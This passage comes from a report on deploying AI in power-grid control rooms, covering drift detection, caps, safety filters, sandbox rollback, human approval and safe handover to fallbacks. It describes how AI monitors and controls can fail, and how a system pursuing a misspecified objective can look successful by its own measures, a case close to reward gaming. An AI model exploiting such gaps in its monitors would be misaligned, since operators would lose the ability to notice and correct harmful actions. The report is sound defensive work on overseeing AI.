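In simulations, detection took 5% to 55% longer than calculated. A detector that ignored persistence was set to average at least 200 days between false alarms, but when persistence was strong, it raised one after 75 days on average.

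Nikseresht's detector, run on PJM's data from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, raised an alarm on 5 April 2020 and dated the shift in demand to 9 March. It estimated that demand had fallen by 3.89 gigawatts (GW), about 4% of the average. For ISO New England, 8 of 11 alarms over nine years matched documented events, all of them storms that cut power or halted activity. These alarms therefore identified real changes in demand, but not necessarily faults in the model. They also hardly improved the forecasts, because the model already adjusted to its recent errors. Nikseresht argues that their value is in showing operators when demand changed and by how much.

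Drift monitoring doesn't work when the outcome stays unknown. A contingency-screening model may wrongly rank a dangerous equipment loss as harmless, but the operator won't find out unless that loss occurs. Staff can instead run the full calculation on a random sample of the cases the model discarded. If they check 300 and find none dangerous, they can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the discarded cases are dangerous.

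When staff approve each recommendation, the share they reject is another useful measure. Suppose they normally reject 4 out of 100 and then reject 12 of the next 100. If the true rate were still 4%, a sample of 100 would have that many rejections less than once in 1,000 times. The cause could be a bad update, a change in the network or a new member of staff, so it helps if staff record why they reject a recommendation. Their reasons may also reveal a misspecification, since experienced staff apply limits that nobody gave the system. A falling rate is harder to interpret, because either the advice has improved or staff have stopped checking it.

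### Why misspecification is hardest to detect

Most of these monitors can fail to detect that a system is following the wrong objective. If the battery's penalty for lost supply is set at $1,000 per MWh instead of $10,000, the inputs look ordinary, the forecast of a 5% risk is correct, and selling the energy breaks no physical limit. A performance report based on the system's own objective would show an expected gain of $20,000 from every sale, while by the operator's values each sale loses $25,000 on average. Automated detectors may not help much, since the ones Pan and colleagues tested did little better than chance on some tasks.

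The operator therefore has to measure separately whether its own goals are being met. Lost supply matters most, but it happens too rarely to give an early warning. Measuring the energy left in the battery during high-risk hours would reveal the problem after the first sale. For a switching controller, a useful measure is the share of hours in which the grid could have survived the loss of any one element. For a restoration tool, a useful measure might be how long hospitals waited for power.

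It makes sense for the operator to add many of these measures to the objective, but a measure that the system tries to maximise is no longer an independent check. The operator should therefore keep some measures out of training and tuning.

Staff may also recognise a bad decision that they could not have described in advance. An operator could ask them to judge 50 randomly chosen decisions a month without seeing the system's score. If 5% of decisions were unacceptable, there would be a 92% chance that the sample contained at least one. If only 0.1% were unacceptable, the chance would be about 5%. Taking more of the sample from hours when the grid was under stress would raise the chance of finding one, because saving money is most likely to conflict with keeping the power on during those hours.

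## Containing a fault

Monitoring can take days to reveal a drifting forecast and may never reveal a wrong objective. Until staff find the fault, the harm depends on what the system can do to the grid and what else can stop the system.

### Permissions and caps

The tightest restriction is to give an AI system no connection to equipment. The Dutch transmission operator TenneT does this with GridOptions, a tool that looks up to 24 hours ahead for overloaded lines and suggests ways to rearrange the network. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, call it one of the first AI-based tools of its kind in a transmission control room. The operators choose a plan themselves and arrange the switching. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls this "AI-assisted full human control".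 If GridOptions crashes, no switch moves, and a bad plan changes the network only if a person acts on it.

When an AI controls equipment, it makes sense to limit its permissions according to the damage a wrong command could do. Stewart and colleagues contrast customer energy reports, which can tolerate a good deal of automation, with high-consequence actions such as protection. A battery controller's account might allow it to change the battery's output but not to open a switch, alter a line limit or extend its own permissions. The computer that receives the commands has to enforce these restrictions, because a written instruction to the AI can't stop it from exceeding them.

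Caps limit the size and speed of the changes that remain allowed. If C is the largest total change the controller may make, r the fastest rate of change, and t the time staff need to notice a fault and stop it, then

largest wrong change = the smaller of C and r × t

Suppose a controller runs batteries that are discharging 800 MW, and the operator has 500 MW in reserve. Without caps, one wrong command could remove all 800 MW at once. If a cap limited changes to 20 MW per minute and staff took 15 minutes to stop the controller, the grid would lose 300 MW, which the reserve could cover. If they took 30 minutes, it would lose 600 MW, so the rate cap protects the grid only if monitoring is quick enough. A cap of 400 MW on the total change would keep the loss within the reserve however long staff took.

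The caps have to apply to the whole fleet. If 800 batteries of 1 MW may each change their output by 1 MW per minute, the fleet can still remove 800 MW in one minute.

Caps also slow down useful actions. If a power station fails and the grid needs 300 MW from these batteries immediately, a controller limited to 20 MW per minute is too slow. The operator can leave that response to the batteries' fixed frequency controls, which don't need the AI. RAND found a similar trade-off in simulations that limited AI users to small steps.

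### Checking an action before execution

A power-flow check tries out a command on a copy of the network model before any equipment moves. The software applies the proposed change and looks for voltages and angles that satisfy an equation at every bus i:

Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σ Vⱼ [Gᵢⱼ cos(δᵢ − δⱼ) + Bᵢⱼ sin(δᵢ − δⱼ)]

Here Pᵢ is the power entering the network at that bus, V is voltage, and δ is how far the voltage wave at a bus is ahead of a common reference. G and B describe the electrical properties of the network between the buses, and the sum covers all buses j. A similar equation covers reactive power. The software then compares the resulting voltages and line flows with their limits and repeats the calculation for each contingency and each intermediate switching step.

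The result goes out of date quickly. Suppose the check finds that a line with a limit of 1,000 MW will carry 980 MW, and the flow is rising by 10 MW per minute. If an engineer approves the command three minutes later, the line will carry 1,010 MW. The software should therefore repeat the check just before it sends the command.

A simple check can only accept or reject a command, but a safety filter can also correct it by choosing the nearest allowed action:

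minimise ‖u − u_AI‖² subject to g(u, x) ≤ 0 for every x in X

The AI proposes u_AI, and the filter sends u to the equipment. The term ‖u − u_AI‖² is the sum of the squared differences between them. As before, g is the largest amount by which any limit is exceeded, and X is the set of conditions the operator chooses to allow for, including contingencies. If the proposal stays within every limit, the smallest possible difference is zero, so the filter passes the proposal on unchanged.

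Suppose a line carries 940 MW and has a limit of 1,000 MW. The AI proposes to discharge battery A at 60 MW and battery B at 40 MW. Each megawatt from A adds 0.8 MW to the line and each megawatt from B adds 0.5 MW, so the line would carry 1,008 MW. For a single limit of this kind, the nearest allowed action is

u = u_AI − a × (a · u_AI − b) / (a · a)

where a lists the two effects, 0.8 and 0.5, and b is the spare capacity of 60 MW. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The proposal exceeds the spare capacity by 8 MW, and a · a is 0.89, so the filter reduces A by 7.2 MW and B by 4.5 MW. If the lost output is worth $200 per MWh, the results are as follows.

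| Action | Battery A | Battery B | Overload | Cost of lost output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's proposal, without a filter | 60 MW | 40 MW | 8 MW | None |
| Nearest allowed action | 52.8 MW | 35.5 MW | None | About $2,340 an hour |
| Cheapest allowed action | 50 MW | 40 MW | None | $2,000 an hour |

The formula measures distance in megawatts, regardless of their value, so the nearest action is not the cheapest. Reducing only battery A costs less, because each megawatt from A has more effect on the line.

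This example is invented, but Bahi and Masrur tested a related safeguard, an automatic correction that kept every voltage on their simulated network within its limits. An operator comparing such safeguards also needs to know how much useful battery operation each one blocks, because a filter that switched every battery off could also prevent many overloads.

Some decisions have no nearby alternative. A switch is either open or closed, so if the filter blocks the AI from opening a line, the nearest allowed action may be to leave it closed, and the problem the AI was trying to solve remains. After a serious failure, there may be no action that meets every limit. If a line is 100 MW over its limit and the batteries can relieve only 60 MW, the optimisation has no solution. Engineers have to decide in advance whether the filter should then reduce the overload as far as it can, hand over to a simpler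 controller or call a person.

### Limits that nobody wrote

A safety filter enforces only the limits in its specification. In the earlier battery example, the penalty for lost supply was too low, so the scheduler sold energy that the operator would have wanted to keep. If the sale didn't overload a line or push a voltage out of range, the filter would pass on the harmful command unchanged and log no violations.

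The operator could add a rule that the battery must keep its charge whenever the estimated chance of an emergency is above 2.5%, the break-even point with the correct penalty. This would block the sale when the model estimates 5%, but not when it wrongly estimates 1%. A rule to keep 40 MWh in the battery at all times needs no forecast, but on a quiet day the operator would give up $10,000 of the extra income from selling. Like the earlier rule for protecting a promised reserve, this one needs an exception for real emergencies.

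If the people who wrote the objective also write the filter's limits, they are likely to overlook the same things. Control-room staff who did not work on the objective are more likely to notice what is missing. The filter should also get its data from a different source than the controller. If both use a line limit of 1,200 MW when the real one is 1,000 MW, the filter will approve an overload.

### Grid-Agent's trial runs

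*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests a language model's plans before accepting them. The system first lists the network's violations, meaning voltages outside their range, overloaded lines and disconnected buses. The language model then proposes a series of actions, under instructions to try switching first, then batteries, and to cut customers' demand only as a last resort.

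Another part of Grid-Agent carries out the plan in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the simulated network. A validator then recalculates the power flow to check whether the plan removed the violations without creating new ones. If the plan did not improve the network's condition, Grid-Agent restores the copy to its earlier state, a step called rollback, and asks for another plan.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three standard networks, the largest with 69 buses. In the seven scenarios they describe, the problems ranged from a few overloaded lines to 29 simultaneous violations, and two scenarios began with part of the network cut off. They compared six language models from OpenAI and Google. Four, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, resolved every scenario, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite resolved 63% and GPT-4.1 nano 44%. GPT-4.1 nano hardly ever cut demand, which may explain some of its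 failures. The fastest model took under 6 seconds on average, and the two largest took more than 16.

The weaker models show why a sandbox is useful, since a plan that fails there wastes time but damages nothing. The tests don't show how much harm rollback prevented, because Zhang and colleagues compared the language models only with one another, not with a version of Grid-Agent without rollback. They leave a comparison with conventional optimisation software for later work. Their step-by-step algorithm omits the rollback that the text describes.

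The validator checks for violations only in the network as it stands after the plan, so a plan could pass and still leave the grid unable to survive the loss of another line. The simulation also lets Grid-Agent choose where to place a battery, whereas a real control room can use only batteries that are already there. Zhang and colleagues present the system as an exploration, not a finished product, but they conclude that its safeguards make it suitable for critical infrastructure. Tests on small simulated networks are not enough to support that conclusion.

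### Actions that cannot be undone in time

Grid-Agent's rollback restores a copy of the network, which is just data. On a real grid, reversing a command takes time and may not reverse its effects. An action is reversible in practice only if

time to notice + time to reverse < time until harm

By this test, several ordinary grid actions can be irreversible.

| Action | How to reverse it | Why that may be too late |
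|---|---|---|
| Discharging a battery | Recharge it | Putting back 100 MWh at 50 MW takes at least two hours |
| Shutting down a power station | Restart it | Some stations take hours to start |
| Opening a line | Close it again | Other lines may overload first, or the waves at the two ends may drift too far apart to reconnect safely |
| Disconnecting customers | Reconnect them | Someone may already have come to harm without power, and the reconnection may fail |
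| Switching on a line where a crew is working | Switch it off | The current may already have killed someone |

Duke's tool for rotating outages, which froze when it tried to restore customers, is an example of a failed reconnection.

Whether a command can be reversed in time depends on the state of the network. If an AI opens a line by mistake at 3 am in mild weather, operators may have an hour to correct it, but during a heatwave they may have only a few minutes. Permissions could reflect this, for example by letting an AI open a line only when the network could then withstand the loss of another. For actions that endanger people directly, such as switching on a line while a crew is working on it, the crew's own locks and earthing equipment should prevent an accident even if every computer is wrong.

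Protection devices are a last safeguard that does not depend on the AI, because they take their own measurements. The operator should keep them independent by not letting the AI change their settings or block their commands. But protection saves equipment by disconnecting it, which can make an outage worse, as it did when the Sammis–Star line was disconnected in 2003. Operators therefore need the earlier safeguards to work before protection has to act.

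### Does human approval make AI safe?

People can notice problems that nobody wrote down, which no safety filter can do. It therefore seems reasonable to let an AI recommend anything as long as a person has to approve it. For this to work, the person must have time to check the recommendation, have information that does not come from the AI, be able to recognise the error, and be willing to overrule it. The chance that a person stops a harmful action is

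P = t × i × r × w

where the four factors are the chances of meeting these conditions, each given that the earlier ones are met. If each is 90%, P is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and a third of the harmful recommendations get through.

#### Time

GridOptions plans hours ahead, so its users usually have plenty of time. At the other extreme, nobody has time to approve a response in the first seconds after a power station fails. Many control-room decisions fall in between.

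In *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied such decisions in a simulated control room at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. In trials of about ten minutes, a power engineer had to identify a dangerous contingency, choose a remedy and carry it out on a simulated grid. The researchers measured the intervals between his heartbeats, which vary less under mental effort. The variation fell clearly between the third and fifth minutes and generally stayed low in longer trials.

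A dispatch program that runs every five minutes produces 144 results in a 12-hour shift. If reviewing each one took ten minutes, a shift's results would take 24 hours. Staff can realistically approve each action only when there are few, so for frequent decisions they have to rely on automatic checks and look at the exceptions.

The operator also has to decide what happens if nobody responds. If the AI goes ahead after two minutes without a response, it may act simply because staff were too busy to review the action. If it waits, an overload may continue while the person deals with something else. Waiting is usually the better default for actions that are hard to undo, provided a fallback can handle the emergency.

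#### Independent information

GridOptions lets users check a recommendation by opening a table of calculated line flows, seeing which lines would still be heavily loaded, and inspecting the exact switching actions in a drawing of the substation. But what all these screens show depends on the data source users choose at the start of each session. If the data are wrong, the predicted overload, the proposed remedy and the evidence for it could all be wrong in the same way.

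Control-room tools may be somewhat independent of each other by accident. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) found in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* that the main tools have few links to each other, so staff have to read several outputs separately and draw their own conclusions. They see better links as an opportunity for automation, which would save work. But an assistant that merges everything into one summary could hide a disagreement between two tools that would have revealed a fault. Keeping the original readings on a separate screen would be safer.

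#### Recognising the error

Staff can miss a problem that accurate information shows, even when they are not flooded with alarms. Cassiadoro and colleagues warn that repetitive tasks become boring, which lowers mental activity and raises the risk of error. Approving one correct recommendation after another could easily have this effect.

Their findings also point to a difficulty with emergency tasks that employees must stay able to perform but may never face in a whole career. If AI takes over more of the routine work, staff will get less practice at the skills they need to judge its advice in an emergency.

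TenneT's test of GridOptions gives little evidence of whether operators can spot bad advice. All eight senior operators who use the tool took part, in the control room. They worked through 11 small tasks, such as finding an overload and choosing a plan. Four needed no help, two had a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often, but nobody failed. Viebahn and colleagues scored performance at 90 out of 100 and trust at 69.2.

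These results show that operators can use the tool. But as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, the test never included a poor recommendation, so it could not show whether operators would catch one. Even if all eight had caught one planted error, the true miss rate could still have been as high as 31%, by the same reasoning as for a clean test record. The test also found almost no workload, but in only three operators, two of whom had been selected for doing well in the earlier tasks. A storm would put operators under much more pressure.

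Larger experiments are possible in other industries. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) reports an experiment in which 92 people trained in chemical engineering worked in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. They were split into four groups of 23, one of which had AI support. Even if everyone in a group caught a planted error, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 12%. The participants' average age was 25, so most were not experienced operators, and experienced grid operators might behave differently.

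#### Willingness to overrule

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so the count is approximate.

Whether a study found bias seems to depend on who took part. Five of the studies that found bias paid online workers to judge matters they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Three others gave experts work that resembled their real jobs, and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no reason to check the AI's advice properly.

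This is encouraging for control rooms, where operators are experts and mistakes have serious consequences. But seven studies of experts are not many, and people may check more carefully when they know that researchers are watching. The survey also found that most of the studies that found bias asked participants to predict something, which is harder than judging what is in front of them. Grid operators have to make predictions whenever they ask what would happen if a line disconnected.

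The engineer in the Pacific Northwest experiment had the opposite problem. A neural network called ACAT suggested remedies in half of his trials, but he often ignored them and relied on the operating manual and his own experience. He was slightly faster without ACAT, though the difference was not statistically significant. With ACAT, his mental effort rose slightly earlier, perhaps because he was examining advice he did not trust.

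He had good reasons to doubt ACAT. It identified places by bus number instead of substation name, its advice often departed from normal practice, and it was an early prototype that he had used for only a few days. A single participant can't show how operators in general behave, but his case shows that automation bias is not inevitable, even when an AI offers a ready answer.

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022), a longer account of the same experiment, points out that both too much and too little trust cause harm. Someone who rejects every recommendation will stop all the dangerous ones but make the AI useless. An operator should therefore record how often staff reject good advice as well as how often they accept bad advice.

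### Can design and training preserve judgement?

Better screens and regular practice might correct many of these weaknesses. GridOptions shows operators several plans, with evidence for and against each, instead of one plan to accept or reject. Viebahn and colleagues argue that this draws on the operators' expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. An operator who has to choose between plans can't just click "approve". But all the plans may share a fault, such as a demand forecast that is too low or a missing limit, and comparing them would not reveal it.

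In *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster criticise current tools, including GridOptions, for helping in only one direction. They want operators and AI to refine a plan together, and offer interface guidelines for different timeframes. An operator might tell the tool that a crew is working at one substation and receive new plans that leave that substation unchanged. This could bring unwritten limits into a decision before it causes harm. An AI could also warn staff early when its confidence is low, which would give them more time but would not help with errors it makes when its confidence is high.

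Explanations may help people stay aware of what is happening, but the evidence is hard to interpret. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) studied people working with an AI adviser trained by reinforcement learning. Participants who paid more attention to its advice, or understood it better, tended to be more aware of the situation. The advice may have made them more aware, or more alert participants may have paid more attention to everything, including the advice. Participants also tended to rate the AI as extra work.

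Training can give operators practice at catching rare errors. If one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous and an operator reviews 50 per shift, the operator will see a dangerous one every 20 shifts on average. In a simulator, trainers can plant an error in every tenth recommendation and measure how many the operator catches. As well as impossible numbers, the planted errors should include wrong objectives, such as a plan that respects every line limit but restores power to a hospital last.

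Design and training therefore seem able to preserve human judgement when decisions allow enough time and aren't too frequent. The two experiments with grid operators don't show how well this works, because neither tested whether operators would reject a convincing but dangerous recommendation. Until someone runs that test, it is safer to treat human approval as one safeguard among several and keep the caps, filters and protection.

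### When switching off is dangerous

Cassiadoro and colleagues list six things control-room staff need from a new tool, including the ability to take manual control if the tool malfunctions or "fails to function in the desired manner". This wording covers a wrong objective as well as a crash. But an AI in active control may be providing a service the grid depends on, and switching off the AI can remove that service.

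Suppose an AI controls a fleet of batteries that is supplying 600 MW during the evening peak. An engineer notices strange commands and presses a stop button that sets every battery to zero. On the 30,000 MVA grid in the earlier calculation, frequency would start to fall at

50 × 600 / (2 × 4 × 30,000) = 0.125 Hz per second

The grid would have lost as much power as if a large generator had failed. If the fleet instead reduced its output by 20 MW per minute, the reduction would take 30 minutes, long enough for fast gas turbines to replace the lost power.

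The stop button should therefore block new commands from the AI without automatically stopping the equipment. The batteries could then hold their present output while someone takes over. With 900 MWh left in the fleet, they could supply 600 MW for 90 minutes. But holding is wrong if the present output is the problem, as when batteries are charging during a shortage. Staff need a separate command that moves the equipment to a chosen safe setting at a controlled speed.

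The fallback must also be able to handle the workload. If the fleet has 400 batteries and one person needs a minute to set each by hand, taking over would take six hours and 40 minutes. Manual control is realistic for a single large power station but not for this fleet, which needs a simple automatic fallback, such as a fixed schedule that an engineer approved the day before. The schedule would earn less than the AI but would not depend on the AI's model, objective or live price feed.

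A safe handover needs several steps in the right order:

1. The control system blocks new commands from the AI and cancels any still waiting to run.
2. The equipment holds its present settings, unless they are causing harm.
3. The fallback, or the person taking over, receives the current measurements, the AI's recent actions and the limits in force.
4. The control system gives command to the fallback alone, so that two controllers cannot work against each other.
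5. The fallback moves gradually from the present settings to its own, while staff check the meters to see that the equipment responds.
6. The AI stays locked out until staff have found the cause and decided to restore it.

The equipment must be able to hold its settings for longer than steps 3 and 4 take. If a person needs 15 minutes to understand the situation but the battery has only 10 minutes of energy left, the handover will fail even if everyone follows the procedure. The control system could require the AI to always keep enough energy in reserve for a handover.

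The lockout in step 6 prevents control from switching rapidly between the AI and the fallback. Without it, a reading near an alarm threshold could return control to the AI every few minutes, and each change would disturb the grid. For a large fleet, staff may also want to hand over one group of batteries at a time so that a fault in the fallback doesn't affect them all at once. The identical controls at the Virginia data centres had a similar simultaneous effect.

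The detector of unfamiliar conditions in the earlier example would raise 437 false alarms a year. If each caused a handover, the fallback would take over unnecessarily more than once a day. This is tolerable only if the handover causes almost no disturbance, though it would provide regular practice. An operator who almost never uses the fallback should schedule tests in calm weather, with real equipment and enough reserve to cover a failure, because the first full-scale test may otherwise come during an emergency.

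## Risk management programmes

A safety filter's limits may be right when engineers install it but wrong a year later because a crew has rebuilt a line and nobody told the people who maintain the filter. A risk management programme makes particular people responsible for tasks such as reporting these changes, and records whether they do them. In several of the failures described earlier, this kind of organisation would have helped more than better software. For example, MISO's analyst forgot to turn the estimator's trigger back on, and FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the servers without asking the control room whether the alarms worked.

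### What a programme adds

A risk management programme starts with an inventory of every AI system the operator uses, including models inside purchased software and field devices. Each entry should list the software version, the data sources, the fallback, and the programs or equipment that receive the output. The inventory can also reveal shared dependencies, such as a price forecast used by batteries from several sellers.

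Each system needs a named owner who knows what it is for and is responsible for its settings. A supplier can't fill this role, because it doesn't know all the operator's goals. Someone other than the owner should approve the system's release, since people who have spent a year on a project may be reluctant to stop it.

Release should depend on conditions that the operator writes down before testing begins. Stewart and colleagues suggest letting an AI act without approval once it has met clear criteria, and give correct recommendations 99% of the time as an example. For a controller that acts every five minutes, that would still allow almost three wrong actions a day. A better limit takes the cost of errors into account:

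p ≤ L / (N × C)

Here p is the acceptable share of wrong decisions, L the yearly loss the operator will accept, N the number of decisions per year and C the average loss from a wrong one. In the battery example, a wrong sale loses $25,000 on average. If the scheduler decides every hour and the operator accepts losses of $250,000 a year, at most 0.11% of decisions can be wrong. If a tool drafts 100,000 customer messages a year and each error costs $5 to correct, it could be wrong 5% of the time and lose $25,000 a year. The formula uses averages, so a system that could black out a city also needs a limit on its worst single action.

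After release, change control requires staff to record each change, test whatever it could affect and get approval before it takes effect. For an AI system, changes include retraining, a new data feed and an update to a model that the supplier hosts. They also include changes to the grid, and Stewart and colleagues give the example of a new solar farm, which the forecasting model has to take into account. The operator's contract should require the supplier to announce updates and let the operator stay on the tested version until it has tested and approved the new one.

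Incident reports should cover near misses as well as outages. If staff reject a dangerous recommendation and nobody records it, the next shift may accept a similar one. Reports should also preserve the records investigators need to tell the four kinds of fault apart.

Finally, the person on shift should have the authority to withdraw a system at any hour without asking anyone, while returning it to use should require the owner's approval. This rule has to be in place before an emergency, because the trading department will defend a battery that earns an extra $25,000 from each sale, and a control-room operator shouldn't have to persuade them during one.

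### NIST's four functions

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a widely used general scheme for risk management programmes. It groups the work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is voluntary and applies to any industry.

The demand-forecasting model whose training data stop at −5°C can illustrate the four functions. Under "govern", managers name an owner, add the model to the inventory and decide how large a forecast error they can accept. Under "map", staff establish what the forecast is for and who could suffer if it is wrong. They find that it feeds the dispatch program directly and that a low forecast is more dangerous than a high one. Under "measure", they score the forecasts for the coldest hours separately and discover the error. Under "manage", the owner decides to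 release the model only for milder weather and to use a conventional forecast below −5°C. If demand patterns change later, staff return to an earlier function and revise their work.

An operator can use the framework to organise these decisions but still has to make them, so two utilities could both follow it and accept very different forecast errors. NIST is revising version 1.0, so a programme that refers to the framework should record which version it follows.

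A version for critical infrastructure is still at the planning stage. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced it on 7 April and invited operators to describe uses, problems and existing rules. No public draft seems to have appeared by October. The planned profile would help operators choose risk management practices and explain their requirements to developers and suppliers. It would also deal with old equipment, scattered sites and limited resources, all familiar problems for electric utilities.

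Sheh and Stanley list properties that critical infrastructure needs from AI, including deterministic behaviour (the same input gives the same output) and graceful degradation (performance declines gradually instead of suddenly). Their examples include a plant-monitoring system that checks whether conditions have moved outside those in which engineers verified it, and an optimiser that alerts a supervisor as its performance declines.

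These properties would help most with malfunctions and learned-model errors. A deterministic scheduler with a penalty of $1,000 would make the same wrong sale every time, so there would be no decline in performance to report. The note's plan to guide "requirements analysis" could cover misspecification if the finished profile includes instructions for operators to check the objective against what control-room staff want.

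### Idaho's ranking of uses

A programme can't give every system the same attention. Stewart and colleagues' white paper for Idaho National Laboratory offers a way to rank them, beginning with three properties of the AI system:

- availability, the share of the time that it works
- accuracy, including when measurements are poor or equipment has failed
- delay, the time from measurement to usable output

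How much each property matters depends on the use. If a fault-location tool stops working, staff can usually find the fault by hand, but if it gives the wrong location, a crew may dig in the wrong place. If the outage management system stops, customers may wait much longer for power. Planning studies can tolerate delay, but a device that detects a falling line to prevent a wildfire can't. An availability of 99.9% allows nearly nine hours of downtime a year, which could be harmless for the planning study but disastrous for the wildfire device.

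The next step is to ask what a failure would do to the utility and its customers. Stewart and colleagues use nine criteria, including the size and length of an outage, danger to people, damage to equipment, cost, and people's ability to reason about the system. Outages range from a single home to a whole region, and costs from a small loss to bankruptcy. They apply the criteria to 11 uses of AI and colour each one from green to red. For some uses, they also rank the consequences of not adopting AI.

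| Use | Consequence if the AI goes wrong | Consequence of doing without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | Lowest | Low |
| Fault location | Moderate to high | High |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Moderate |

The two rankings are more useful together than alone. Autonomous control has the most dangerous failures, and a utility loses only moderately by going without it, so it makes sense to wait for strong evidence before using it. Fault location has more to offer, and its failures do less harm when a crew checks the suggested location before switching anything. The rankings are expert judgements, not measurements, and Stewart and colleagues warn that a use they rate moderate could rate high at another utility, depending on how the AI is connected and how much people rely on it.

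### Adding accidents to a list of attacks

A larger limitation of the Idaho ranking, for anyone concerned with unintentional faults, is that its categories come from a 2023 list of ten machine-learning threats by OWASP, a software security organisation. Stewart and colleagues ask, for example, what would happen if someone fed false sensor readings to a maintenance model or tampered with a fault-location model's training data.

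Many of these attacks have accidental counterparts. A broken sensor can also supply false readings, and a clerk can mislabel training data by mistake. Some of the Idaho examples need no attacker. In one, technicians' mistaken feedback gradually teaches a fault-location model to ignore certain anomalies. But three of the ten threats concern the theft of a model or of information about its training data, which would not by itself make the AI give a wrong answer.

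No attack on the list corresponds to a wrong objective. Checking availability, accuracy and delay doesn't reveal one either, because the battery scheduler with the wrong penalty could do well on all three. An operator therefore also needs to ask whether the system would do what the operator wants if it worked perfectly.

Elsewhere in the white paper, Stewart and colleagues warn of unintentional risks, including models that fail as the grid changes, forecast errors that leave too little reserve, and staff who stop making manual checks. Adding columns for misspecification, learned-model errors, implementation faults and malfunctions would bring these risks into the ranking.

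The operator should also estimate how often each fault is likely to occur. Suppose a successful attack on a battery fleet would cost $5 million but happens once in 50 years, an average of $100,000 a year, while a wrong objective causes ten bad sales a year that cost $250,000 in total. Ranking the two by their worst single event would put the attack first, even though the wrong objective loses more money on average. A utility that could not survive a $5 million loss might still put the attack first, so the programme should record both the worst single loss and the average annual loss.

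Several entries in the appendix appear to have moved down a row. The risks listed beside cybersecurity operations concern market bidding, and those beside customer load management concern missed cyberattacks. Anyone who copies the appendix should check its entries first.

Stewart and colleagues also match where a model runs to the consequences of its use, with public cloud services for low-consequence uses, the utility's own computers for more serious ones, and field devices for high-consequence ones. A model in a substation can respond quickly and keep working when communications fail. But moving it there from the cloud doesn't correct a wrong objective, and may make the model harder to update. A utility with 2,000 field devices could need weeks to replace a bad setting that a cloud supplier could change in minutes.

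### Binding rules and official advice

As of October 2026, few binding rules specifically address AI in electricity operations. The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed. It treats AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Suppliers of these systems will have to manage risks throughout the systems' life, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and meet requirements for accuracy and robustness. Utilities that use them will have to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the systems and keep their automatic logs for at least six months.

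These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including electricity supply. Operators can prepare now but do not yet have to comply.

The term "safety component" may also exclude some systems that could cause an outage. The Act's recitals, as adopted in 2024, describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect equipment or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. An AI that detects a dangerous condition and disconnects a line seems to fit this description. A battery scheduler that trades for profit probably doesn't, even if its mistakes could leave the grid short of power. Companies should therefore not treat a system as harmless just because it falls outside this category.

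In the United States, NERC's reliability standards for running the grid become mandatory once FERC approves them, and they apply whatever software an operator uses. One standard requires a monitor that warns control-room staff when their alarm system fails, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003. NERC's security standards also require companies to control configuration changes to important computer systems. But Stewart and colleagues conclude that existing standards are not fully equipped for risks specific to AI. A company could document every change to a scheduler, as the rules require, without checking whether the scheduler's penalty for lost supply was set correctly.

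Other official documents only offer advice. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to learn how AI can fail, consider whether a use justifies the risk, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safes. The document is mainly about security, but most of its advice would also help protect against accidents.

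Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, issued *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* in May 2025. The guidance covers good practice in governance, risk and staff skills, and adds no new legal duties. Companies must still comply with their licence conditions and existing law, so a network company can't excuse an outage by showing that it followed the guidance.

### New York's audit and Connecticut's petition

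Regulators can also require utilities to disclose how they use AI before deciding which rules are needed. The New York order of 17 September 2026 requires such disclosures twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). Rory Christian, who chairs the state's Public Service Commission, said some utilities already use AI and that it may bring net benefits, but also risks. Dennis DiBari of the Department of Public Service called possible AI failures and misconfigurations "a new risk category" for the commission. The commission will use the reports to decide what further regulation is needed.

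The exercise that Walton (2026) calls an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* is so far closer to a census, because the utilities will describe their own systems. There are no findings yet, as the first reports are due around 16 November. The commission's concerns show that regulators take accidental AI faults seriously, but they are not evidence that New York's utilities have had any such faults.

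National Grid, one of the companies affected, told WXXI News that it was reviewing the inquiry and would provide the inventory. It also said it has policies and controls to protect customer data and comply with the law. This reply addresses the commission's concern about privacy but does not explain how the company would detect a misconfigured model.

The reports will be most useful if they distinguish AI that gives advice from AI that controls equipment, and identify AI inside purchased equipment. Officials said they would distinguish types of AI, such as machine learning and generative AI, but the type is a poor guide to the danger. A simple regression that feeds a dispatch program could do more harm than a large language model that answers billing questions. Reports every six months will also miss some changes. If a supplier updates its model every month, a utility could install five versions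 between reports without the commission ever seeing them.

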